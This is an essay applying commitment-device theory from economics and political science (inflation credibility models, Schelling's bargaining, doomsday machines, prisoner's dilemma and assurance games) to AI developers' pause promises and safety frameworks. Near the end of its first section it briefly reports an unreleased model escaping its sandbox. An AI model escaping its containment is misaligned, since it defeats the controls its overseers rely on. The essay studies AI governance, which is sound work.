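# Commitment Devices from Economics and Political Science, Applied to AI Pause Promises

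## What a pause promise is and why a promise may not be enough

A pause promise is a statement by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that it will stop or delay training or releasing a model if a stated condition is met. The condition is usually that a model has become dangerous before the developer can contain it. Several of the largest AI companies have made such promises since 2023, and some have rewritten or withdrawn theirs.

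A pause promise is easy to make before keeping it requires any sacrifice, a problem much older than AI. A government promises low inflation and later finds that a period of low interest rates would help it through an election. A smoker swears off cigarettes on Sunday and wants one on Monday. Economists and political scientists have spent decades studying commitment devices, the arrangements people and governments use to bind themselves before they are tempted, and have a fair amount of evidence on which ones work.

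### Frontier developers and what they have promised

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 defines it as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Frontier developers that also take in more than $500 million a year have heavier duties, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

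A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will handle severe risks from its models. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counted twelve developers that have published one. The titles differ (Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP), but the structure is much the same. A framework names a dangerous level of ability, commits the company to testing for it, and states what the company will do if a model reaches it. Anthropic (2026) describes these as if-then commitments. The trigger is the event or measurement that brings the "then" into force.

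A hypothetical company announces that it will stop training if a model in training can guide a novice through making a biological weapon and the safeguards against misuse and theft are not ready. Eighteen months later, in March, a model reaches that threshold, but the safeguards won't be ready until September. A rival will probably release something comparable in May, and investors have seen a schedule that assumes a launch in June. The danger is the one the company foresaw, but stopping would now mean missing the June launch and probably letting the rival release first. The people who decide whether to stop are also the ones who would bear those losses.

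Real promises are less precise than that. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), calls the commitments voluntary. It also allows the companies to change their approaches, though they must explain the changes publicly. Most of the frameworks that followed were even vaguer on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had a policy of pausing development when safeguards fall short. None earned more than half marks, and eight earned a quarter or less. In its framework, for instance, xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

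A company can comply with an if-then commitment either by having the safeguards ready in time or by stopping. Companies have used the first option, which is cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. So these commitments can lead a company to spend money and effort, but it is harder to say whether they can lead it to give up a model or accept a six-month delay.

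### Ulysses and the mast

The standard illustration of self-binding comes from Homer's *Odyssey* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1919). Ulysses (Odysseus in the Greek) must sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. The goddess Circe tells him in advance what will happen and what to do. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him hand and foot to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. When the song begins, he wants to go to the Sirens and signals to the men to free him. They row on, and two of them get up and add more rope. They untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

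Ulysses assumes that his willpower will fail and has himself bound for a limited time, so that giving in to the song changes nothing. The men who hold the ropes cannot hear the song, so they are not tempted, and they know beforehand which of his commands to ignore.

A commitment device is an arrangement made now that removes a later option or penalizes taking it. The ropes removed an option, but most modern devices attach a penalty instead. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, give the example of a runner who plans to run ten miles but suspects she will want to walk. Before leaving, she signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she does. The contract works only if, when her legs hurt, losing $1,000 seems worse to her than running on. Otherwise she walks anyway and ends up $1,000 poorer than if she had signed nothing. Bryan and colleagues call a device "hard" if it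 carries large penalties or rewards and "soft" if the penalty is little more than embarrassment, and they treat the difference as a matter of degree.

They also raise a problem that is easy to miss in the Ulysses story. The runner who signs the contract and the runner who wants to walk disagree, and it is not obvious which to believe. The later one may have better information, because she can feel her legs. Circe told Ulysses exactly what the danger was, but a frontier developer makes its promise about models that do not exist yet. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its pre-set capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. A device that stops a company from yielding to temptation will also stop it from correcting a mistake, unless the device is carefully designed.

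### Credible promises

A promise is credible when others believe it because the promiser will have a reason to keep it when the time comes, or will have no choice. A sincere promise may not be credible. The company in the made-up case may have meant what it said, and an outsider who knew that could still expect it to continue training in March. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out when the time comes. They have modeled it formally since the 1970s.

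In an essay of November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it is possible to build AI safely and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is a pause promise with no commitment device attached. Its trigger is the company's own belief, which outsiders cannot observe, and it does not change what the company would lose by stopping or who would decide. Amodei may well keep the promise, but a reader who doubts it can judge it only by his character and the company's record. Such doubt is common. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) identified the lack of trust in the industry as the critical barrier to oversight.

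Writing the promise into a formal policy gives only limited assurance, because whoever writes a policy can usually rewrite it. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, argues that commitments based on rules are never fully credible for this reason. Unlike a physical restraint, a rule holds only as long as enough people expect it to, and even a constitutional clause that forbids amendment can itself be amended.

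Safety frameworks are near the soft end of this range. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes to these commitments weakened or removed them. On a strict reading, the companies' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64 percent of the material changes. The 75 percent figure is probably somewhat high, since Zhu counted a commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakened, but the overall trend is clearly toward weaker commitments.

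SB 53, in effect since January 2026, made the frameworks slightly more binding by requiring large frontier developers to comply with the framework they publish. But developers still decide what the framework contains, and they can loosen it if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to the requirement.

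### Temptation and rivalry

A pause faces two problems that discussions of AI policy often conflate. The first is temptation, meaning that the developer itself would rather continue when the trigger comes. The second is rivalry, meaning that competitors may continue even if the developer stops.

Ulysses had only temptation to resist. He was not racing another ship, his safety did not depend on what other captains did, and the ropes did not slow his voyage because his crew kept rowing. A developer that pauses does halt its own progress, and it has rivals. In the November essay excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that a few months at most usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. On those figures, a leader that paused for half a year could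 lose its place. The pause might also achieve little, since a company that had promised nothing would develop the dangerous capability anyway.

A device that solves one of these difficulties may not solve the other. If a developer gives the decision to halt to a board that its managers can neither overrule nor dismiss, that might deal with temptation completely, but it would not stop another company's training run. If all the leading developers agree to stop together, each has less reason to fear falling behind, but each is still tempted to train in secret, because it would gain by doing so while the others kept their word. Every signatory therefore still needs something that holds it to the agreement.

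Definitions of commitment reflect this split. Bryan and colleagues limit theirs to cases where the person making the plan is also the main threat to it, which excludes devices meant to influence others, such as the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Sánchez-Cuenca defines commitment more broadly, to include groups whose members would all gain from cooperating but would each rather leave the effort to the others. The natural device for such a group is a conditional commitment, a binding promise to act in a given way only if a rival does the same. However, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the ability to commit credibly is useful for extortion and brinkmanship as well as cooperation, and a company could in principle bind itself never to pause.

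In practice the two difficulties reinforce each other, because a close rival is much of what makes it tempting to continue. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports both in the same companies: they revise their commitments unilaterally, and when one weakens its standards the others face market pressure to follow. From outside it can be very hard to tell which difficulty is responsible. When Anthropic withdrew its pause promise in February 2026, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This argument from rivalry may be right, but a company that had simply lost the will to stop would have every reason to make it too. The two difficulties need different remedies, because binding a company more tightly to its promise does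 not solve the problem if the company is right that its competitors will continue.

### The devices and the evidence about them

Which features made some commitment devices hold while others failed, and can a frontier developer reproduce those features? Five families of device are relevant. The right-hand column sketches what each might look like in an AI company; some of these versions exist in part and others are hypothetical.

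| Family | How it binds | A frontier developer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Someone who does not share the temptation takes the decision, as an independent central bank does with interest rates | A body outside management with the power to halt training |
| Pegs | The promiser ties itself to a simple public standard, as a government does when it fixes its currency's value against the dollar | A published ceiling on the computing power in a training run |
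| Entrenchment | The rule is harder to change than ordinary rules | A charter clause that only a two-thirds vote can amend |
| Automatic triggers | A stated event sets off the action without a fresh decision | Training that halts by default when a model passes a danger test |
| Personal contracts | The promiser forfeits money or standing on failure | A large deposit that the company loses if it trains on |

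The evidence comes in several forms, and only the AI companies' own track record was gathered with AI pauses in mind. Formal models can show that a bare promise will fail if the promiser weighs gains and losses in a given way, but they can't show how strong the temptation to break it is at any actual company.

Comparisons across countries can show whether a commitment device tends to accompany good outcomes. *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money* (Kovner, 2026) cites studies finding that countries with more independent central banks have had lower inflation. Kovner directs research at a Federal Reserve bank and so may favor independence, but the correlation is well known. The correlation alone does not prove that independence lowered inflation, because a public that hates inflation might produce both. The comparison with AI pauses is also limited, because a central bank does not lose business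 to a competitor when it raises interest rates, as an AI company might when it pauses.

Histories of single cases, such as the collapse of a currency peg, show how a commitment device failed and who put pressure on it. But there are too few of these histories, and too many were chosen for their drama, to give a failure rate that applies to AI. Experiments provide the best evidence of cause because researchers can randomly assign a device to some people and not others. However, most subjects are individuals trying to save money or stop smoking, with modest sums at stake and no rival who gains when they abstain.

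The only direct evidence about pause promises is the conduct of a handful of AI companies over about three years. It can show that a promise failed or that a company stopped, but seldom that the company stopped because it had promised to. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026. The pause came after an unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, so a company that had made no promise might also have paused.

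## The theory of time inconsistency

In 1948 Milton Friedman argued that economic policy should follow fixed rules because governments know too little about when and how strongly their actions take effect. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave a more surprising reason. Even a government that understands the economy and wants exactly what its citizens want can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a rule. The paper was part of the work that won them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

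Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds there, but once houses are built, the best course is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government announces that it will build no levees. People would stay away if they believed this, but they can predict that the government will protect a town once it is at risk. They build houses, and the army engineers then build the dams and levees. Each decision was the best one available at the time, yet a law against building on the plain would have avoided the cost.

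Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if each period's choice is the best one given what has already happened and given that the government will choose the same way later. The best plan is usually inconsistent. People's decisions today depend on what they expect the government to do tomorrow, but by then they have already acted, so the government ignores how those expectations affected their decisions. The consistent policy is also the best one only if people's earlier decisions did not depend on later policy, or did not matter. The problem does not require conflict between groups. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even in a society of households with identical tastes.

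Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a departure, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal policy rules that would take effect only after two years, too late to serve any short-term aim Congress had when it passed them. California's SB 53 imposes no such delay on a developer that loosens its safety framework.

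### Inflation that everyone expects

The paper's main example was inflation. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981; final version published 1983) developed this example into an explanation of why inflation had recently been so high.

Workers and firms agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labor turns out to be cheap, firms hire more people and output goes up. If prices rise just as fast as they expected, output stays where it was. In symbols,

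y = ȳ + a(π − πᵉ)

Here y is output, ȳ is its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that wage-setters expected, and a is the extra output from each point of surprise inflation. Walsh (2017), in *Monetary Theory and Policy*, a graduate textbook, gives a standard form for the policymaker's loss, which the policymaker wants to keep as small as possible:

L = ½[λ(y − ȳ − k)² + π²]

The constant k is how far above normal the policymaker would like output to be, and λ is the weight on missing that target relative to the weight on inflation. Two common reasons for a positive k are that taxes and monopolies may hold output below its efficient level and that politicians may want a boom before an election.

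The policymaker acts after the wage bargains, so it takes πᵉ as given. Putting the first equation into the second and setting the derivative with respect to π equal to zero gives its best choice:

π = (a²λπᵉ + aλk) / (1 + a²λ)

If wage-setters expect zero inflation, the best choice is still above zero. They can see this, so they will not expect zero. The only expectation that comes true is the one that the policymaker will want to confirm, and setting π equal to πᵉ gives

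π = aλk

Let a = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 4, with output and inflation in percent. There are three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public believes a zero-inflation rule and the policymaker keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The public believes the rule and the policymaker breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| The policymaker has discretion and the public foresees its choice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

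The policymaker would most like to surprise people, but it cannot do so regularly because they learn what to expect. With discretion, it ends up with 2 percent inflation and no extra output. It would do better by its own standards if it had no discretion.

This happens even if wage-setters don't solve any equations. QuantEcon's online lecture *The Credibility Problem* includes a version in which people expect last year's inflation to continue. With the numbers above, inflation starts at 1.33 percent, rises to 1.78 and then 1.93, and settles at 2. The lecture attributes the whole loss to the order of moves, since a government that had to set inflation before anyone set wages would choose zero.

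### When reputation is enough

A central bank makes this choice every year, and the public remembers what it chose before. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) asked whether the fear of losing the public's trust could replace a formal rule. In their model, the public believes the bank's promise as long as last period's inflation matched what the public had expected. After a breach, the public expects the discretionary inflation rate for one period and then trusts the bank again.

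In the example, breaking the rule cuts this year's loss from 4 to 2.67, a gain of 1.33, but raises next year's loss from 4 to 6. Let β be the discount factor, the weight that the policymaker puts on next year's losses relative to this year's. The policymaker will keep the rule without a commitment device if 2β is at least 1.33, which means β must be at least 2/3. If the public never trusted the policymaker again after a breach, a β of 0.4 would be enough.

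Barro and Gordon used a slightly different loss function, in which every point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit. With this function, the threat of one period of distrust can't make a promise of zero inflation credible at any discount factor β below 1, but it can support a less ambitious promise. The lowest inflation rate that the policymaker will deliver is (1 − β)/(1 + β) times the discretionary rate, which is about a twentieth of it when β is 0.9 and a third when β is 0.5.

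Reputation fails completely if everyone knows when the relationship will end. In the last period there is no future trust to lose, so the policymaker breaks its word. Everyone expects this, so there is no trust to protect in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end does less damage because it has the same effect as impatience. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that the relationship ends, a policymaker with a discount factor of 0.9 behaves as if the factor were 0.63, just under the 2/3 it needs to keep its word.

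It is also unclear who would organize the punishment. Walsh asks how a large number of separate wage-setters would all settle on the same response to a breach, and Barro and Gordon admitted they could not say how long distrust would last. Hahn (2023), in *Implementing the commitment solution via discretionary policy-making*, proves that in a large class of models there is always an equilibrium in which reputation works as well as full commitment. But there are usually many other equilibria, and according to QuantEcon some are worse than plain discretion, so the theory gives little reason to expect that reputation will work.

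Laboratory results are mixed. Duffy and Heinemann (2018), in *Central Bank Reputation, Cheap Talk and Transparency as Substitutes for Commitment*, paid students to play central bankers and the private sector over repeated rounds. Inflation was higher and welfare lower when central bankers had only their reputations than when they could commit. Letting them announce a non-binding target helped somewhat, but the benefit seemed to fade as players gained experience. In an earlier experiment by Arifovic and Sargent, by contrast, policymakers eventually learned to deliver zero inflation in three quarters of the sessions, though several later failed to keep it there.

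Duffy and Heinemann think the order of moves may explain the difference. Their bankers saw the private sector's forecasts before acting, whereas Arifovic and Sargent's did not and so could not set out to beat them. An AI developer is more like Duffy and Heinemann's bankers, because when it decides whether to pause, it already knows who has joined the company and which bills have died in committee.

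### A pause promise in the same terms

Suppose a developer gains 8 from having its promise to pause believed, because researchers who care about safety accept its job offers, customers and officials trust it, and legislators write lighter rules. If the trigger comes and the developer pauses, it loses a net 6, which is its lost sales and lost lead minus whatever the company itself gains by avoiding an accident. If it breaks the promise, it loses 4 in reputation.

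A developer that has bound itself collects the 8, gives up the 6 and ends up with 2. If others believe its promise but nothing binds it, it collects the 8, keeps training, loses 4 and ends up with 4. If everyone foresees the breach, nobody gives it the 8, it has no reputation for restraint to lose, and it ends up with 0. The ranking is the same as the central bank's.

When the trigger comes, the developer's choice can no longer affect the 8. It would lose 6 by pausing and 4 by breaking its promise, so it continues training. A commitment device must therefore add more than 2 to the loss from breach, and recruits and legislators must be able to see that it does, or they will still withhold the 8. The developer should want such a device, because a penalty of 3 would lead it to pause, leaving it with 2 instead of 0 and never incurring the penalty.

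If the trigger has a one in four chance of arriving, the bound developer can expect 8 minus a quarter of 6, or 6.5, so the promise seems to sacrifice little when the developer signs it. This may be part of why so many companies were willing to sign pledges in 2024. But the penalty has to be just as large as before, because the developer compares 6 with 4 only after the trigger has arrived.

In other cases, no voluntary commitment device will work. If the trigger is certain to occur and a pause would cost the developer 10, being bound leaves it worse off than promising nothing, so only someone with power over the developer could make it pause.

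The 4 is the most fragile of these numbers. It is the value of future dealings with people who would remember the breach, and a developer might expect the next model to bring a lead so large that it would no longer need their goodwill. If the developer thinks there is an even chance of this, the 4 shrinks to 2 and the device must add more than 4. The prospect of such a lead would also raise the cost of pausing. If that cost rose from 6 to 20, the device would have to add more than 18.

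A central bank has no comparable final year. Amodei's estimate of how close the leading companies are suggests that a permanent lead is unlikely, but the developer will act on what it believes when it decides. Barro and Gordon also noted that the simple form of cooperation breaks down if, in even one period, the gain from cheating exceeds the future losses. If a company has kept its word through several delays that required little sacrifice, that is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when the stakes are far higher.

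### Who plays the part of the wage-setters

Wage-setters have leverage over the central bank because they act on their expectations before it sets policy, and they lose money if they trust it wrongly. An AI developer's audiences resemble wage-setters in these respects to different degrees.

Legislators who hold off on regulating are probably the closest match. A legislature that shelves a bill because companies have promised to restrain themselves may not return to it for a year or more, and a developer can train a model in that time. The legislature can punish a breach afterwards with a stricter law, if it still has the votes.

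Recruits also act first. A researcher who turns down another job because of a pause promise can't get those years back. She can resign, though, whereas a worker on a fixed wage would gain little by resigning. The 4 includes the prospect of such resignations.

Investors fit poorly. They put their money in early and may have trouble getting it out, but many would lose more from a pause than from a breach. If they believed the promise, they might pay less for their shares, so being believed could be worth much less than 8 to a company that is raising money.

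A rival might slow down because it trusts a competitor to do the same, and it would then lose if the competitor kept training. But unlike wage-setters, a rival can also exploit a promise that the competitor keeps, so rivalry needs a separate theory.

The weakest point in the analogy is that the general public has the most to lose from a broken pause promise but, unlike wage setters in the inflation models, has no comparable way to respond. In Barro and Gordon's model, the policymaker's losses are society's losses, so the policymaker already counts the harm from inflation. A developer counts harm to strangers only if it cares about them or somebody penalizes it for that harm. The theory can explain why a company would want to bind itself, but how tightly it would do so depends on what its audiences offer in return, which may have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

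### Temptation and new information

The hypothetical developer's model crosses the danger threshold in March, six months before its safeguards are ready, and the developer decides to keep training. Perhaps nothing has changed except that the June launch is now close. Or perhaps its researchers have found that the test was faulty and the model can't guide a novice through making a weapon.

The first case is temptation. The developer expected it when making the promise, which is why the promise needed a commitment device. The second is new information, and a pause would mean a loss of 6 and protect nobody. To tell the cases apart, one can ask whether the developer would have written in an exception had it known the facts when it promised. It would have made one for a faulty test, but not for a nearby launch date, because that exception would have made the promise meaningless.

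Outsiders see the same thing whether a company has given in to temptation or has discovered that its threshold was badly set. In both cases, training continues and the company publishes a statement explaining that the threshold was wrong. A company that has given in has a strong incentive to claim it made a discovery, and its managers may sincerely believe that claim.

Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, analyzed this difficulty for central banks. As Walsh explains it, a bank may have a private forecast of a disturbance and should adjust the money supply to offset it. The public sees unusual money growth but cannot tell whether the bank is managing well or cheating. Punishing every departure would also punish good judgment, but the bank can always supply an explanation, so accepting every one would let it cheat freely.

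How rigid a rule should be then depends on how much the policymaker is likely to learn compared with how strongly it will be tempted. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe treat the design of monetary rules as this trade-off. Walsh gives a condition for the simplest case, a choice between full discretion and a fixed rule that ignores all news. With the numbers used earlier, discretion is better only if the shocks seen by the bank but not by the public have a standard deviation above about 4.9 percent of output. That is more than the 4 percent by which the bank wants to raise output, so the fixed rule is better unless these shocks are very large.

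Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and the balance could easily be the reverse, because a developer may learn a great deal between making the promise and reaching the trigger.

A long record of departures can help outsiders judge whether a developer is responding to evidence or giving in to temptation. Under Barro and Gordon's ideal rule for a policymaker that learns something new each period, surprises average zero. The policymaker inflates more than people expected in some years and less in others, even when less is painful. A developer responding only to evidence should likewise sometimes pause when its written trigger does not require it to. The mostly downward revisions that Zhu counted look more like temptation than honest learning, but a run of reassuring test results or growing pressure from rivals would produce the same pattern.

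A bigger penalty doesn't separate the two cases either. If a developer loses 7 in total by breaking its promise, it will pause whenever it would lose less than 7 by pausing and keep training whenever it would lose more, whether or not the model is dangerous. How much it loses by pausing depends mainly on how close its rivals are and how much the model would earn. So a flat penalty can force a needless pause over a faulty test when competition is weak and still fail to stop a reckless launch when competition is intense. Penalizing only the reckless launch would require someone outside the company to see the test results and judge whether the danger was real.

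## Burning bridges, automatic triggers and irreversible moves

A wage-setter who distrusts the central bank can only ask for higher wages, but a rival company can either speed up or slow down in response to a competitor's commitment. In the 1950s and 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling developed the theory of how commitments influence other parties' choices, mostly with wage talks and nuclear deterrence in mind. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, that negotiators can gain by giving up some of their own freedom.

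In one of Thomas Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000, so he would rather walk away, and the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

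In the military version, an army burns the bridge behind it. An enemy who expects the army to retreat will keep advancing. Schelling explained in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that once the bridge is gone, the enemy has to consider what the army will do when it can only fight.

Such a move works only if the other side can see it. A buyer who keeps his bet secret risks $5,000 for nothing. The move also has to be hard to undo. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, so Schelling suggested betting with many people, because buying them all off might cost too much. Finally, the move has to come before the other side commits. If the seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, the buyer's bet only produces a deadlock. A public statement can replace a bet if the speaker would lose enough standing by backing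 down, a loss that political scientists call an audience cost.

Vague commitments are easy to escape. The roughly 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Schelling thought their deaths would have forced the United States to fight. The Western commitment to the city as a whole was less definite. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments interpreted their obligations as not requiring force. A company has a similar way out if its safety framework lets it judge whether its own safeguards are adequate.

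### The doomsday machine

One way to close such loopholes is to take the decision away from the people who might use them. Ulysses did this when he told his crew to ignore any order to untie him. In 1949 Norway directed its officers to mobilize if the country came under armed attack, even without government orders, and to treat any order to stop as false.

In 1960, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described an extreme automatic trigger in a passage that *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. Because nobody could hesitate or make an exception, an enemy who knew about the machine would have a strong reason not to attack.

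Kahn described the doomsday machine in order to reject it. According to a Hudson Institute paper on his work, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive and cheap, but also safe from accidents and controllable. A coding error could set off the machine, and nobody would be able to intervene. Kahn also expected the Soviet Union to build its own machine with its own list of forbidden acts, and the first rule on each side's list would probably forbid the other side to build one.

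The film *Dr. Strangelove* shows another way an automatic trigger could fail. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans in the 1960s, recounts in *Omnicide* that the film's Soviet leader installs the doomsday machine before telling anyone, so it cannot deter the rogue American commander whose attack sets it off. Ellsberg adds that electronic false alarms have occurred repeatedly. A fully automatic system could have acted on one of them.

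### Binding oneself to hold back

An army with no bridge behind it is a more dangerous opponent, which gives the enemy a reason to stop. But a company that irrevocably stops training becomes a weaker competitor, and its rival may try to take advantage. Whether the rival stops too depends on what it stands to gain, as two simple games show. In each game, the company's payoff is listed first and its rival's second.

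| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| The company pauses, its rival races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| The company races, its rival pauses | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival always gains 1 by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the company pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the company races. If the company commits to an unconditional pause, the rival therefore races and the company gets 0, instead of the 1 it would have had by promising nothing. A stronger commitment device makes this worse, because it stops the company from changing course when it sees the rival pulling ahead.

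Suppose the company instead makes a conditional commitment to pause if the rival pauses and race if the rival races. The rival can then get 3 by pausing or 1 by racing, so it pauses. The company needs a commitment device only for its promise to pause, because once the rival had stopped, the company could get 4 by continuing to train. Its threat to race is already credible, because it would want to race anyway if the rival did. Schelling likewise concluded that in a game of this kind at least one player must be able to bind itself to abstain, so that the other can safely move first. If they have to move at the same time, both must be able to make enforceable promises.

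In the assurance game, the rival prefers pausing together (a payoff of 4) to racing alone (3). It races only if it fears that the company will. An unconditional pause removes that fear, so the rival pauses too, and the company then doesn't want to resume. The company hardly needs a commitment device as long as the rival can see that it has stopped. Even a somewhat doubtful promise would work, because with these payoffs the rival will pause if it thinks the company is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

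Whether an unconditional pause works depends on the rival's payoffs, which depend partly on how dangerous the rival thinks the technology is. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma a developer that races may have an accident that wipes out its gains. If the rival thinks the chance of such an accident is more than one in four, racing alone is worth less than 3 to it, and the game becomes an assurance game.

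By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*) because the signatories thought competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone. Yet one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. If the heads of all the leading companies believed that, they would probably be in an assurance game, and one visible pause might be enough to get the others to pause. A company that isn't sure what its rivals believe has good reason to prefer a conditional promise, and Anthropic now makes some of its commitments depend on what competitors do.

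### Promises that depend on other promises

Conditional promises can be badly defined in ways that unconditional ones can't. If two companies each promise to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both pause or both race. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. The paper's solution is to make each party's commitment depend on the other's commitment, rather than on what the other ends up doing.

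They illustrate this with a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma, each of whom can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse gains by switching to a tough lawyer, because the other spouse's lawyer would then become aggressive too.

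Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game a suitable set of voluntary devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company can guarantee itself 1 by racing, so the devices can support a joint pause that gives each company 3. But they can also support joint racing, or a lopsided bargain in which one company gets barely more than 1. So rivalry alone does not rule out a pause, but the theorem gives no reason to expect companies to settle on one. Kalai and colleagues warn that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in real life.

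An AI company's version of the flexible lawyer might be a charter clause that requires it to pause when a named panel tells it to, provided its rival has adopted the same clause. Reading a rival's charter is easier than monitoring its computers, but the company would also need to know that the rival could not repeal the clause or quietly ignore it. Each company also knows more about its own models than its rival does. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to such cases by letting the devices also reveal private information conditionally.

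*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models pledges in an AI race. In the model, 100 developers race in pairs for a large prize and tend to copy the strategies that do best. Skipping safety precautions makes a developer faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Before a race, the two developers can agree to work safely. A developer that breaks the agreement is slowed down as a penalty, but developers that never agreed face no penalty.

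If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the model's formulas imply that private and collective interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. In the lower part of this range, the most successful strategy was a conditional commitment, in which a developer pledged, worked safely if the other developer had pledged too, raced if it had not, and punished the other for breaking its pledge. When punishing greatly slowed the punisher, some developers pledged and then cheated.

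The main results assume a severe penalty, which cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a developer that takes every precaution. The small fines under SB 53 would not slow a large developer. Han and colleagues also count only the developers' gains and losses, not the harm to other people, which is why racing is the best outcome in their model when the chance of disaster is below a third.

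### Automatic cuts in United States budget law

Congress has been trying to bind itself with automatic triggers for forty years. In 1985 the federal deficit was $212 billion, about 5 percent of national income, and Congress and the president disagreed about what to cut. That year Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set annual deficit limits that fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If forecasts showed the deficit too far above the limit, the president had to order a sequester, an automatic cut divided equally between defense and other spending. Social Security, Medicaid and many other programs were exempt. Senator Phil Gramm, a sponsor of the act, later said that the threat of the cuts was meant to "force compromise and action" and that the aim was never to trigger them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between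 1985 and 2002* (2011).

In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the trigger in *Bowsher v. Synar*. The act had given the final calculation of the cuts to the Comptroller General, an official of the legislative branch, and the Court ruled that such an official could not compel the president to act. In 1987 Congress restored the trigger by giving the calculation to the president's budget office, but it also raised the 1988 deficit limit from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. The limits were also easy to evade, because the test was a forecast based on economic assumptions made in August. Congress could get under the limit by delaying some spending or selling assets, without changing its long-term plans.

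In October 1990 the deficit limit for the coming year was $64 billion, but the forecast was $147.3 billion. The law therefore called for cuts of 34.7 percent in the defense programs it covered and 31.6 percent in the others. Instead, Congress and President George H. W. Bush agreed on a plan to cut deficits by $500 billion over five years and replaced the old targets with limits on new spending and tax decisions. Gramm could reasonably call this a success because the threat helped produce a large compromise, but Congress never made the automatic cuts it had threatened.

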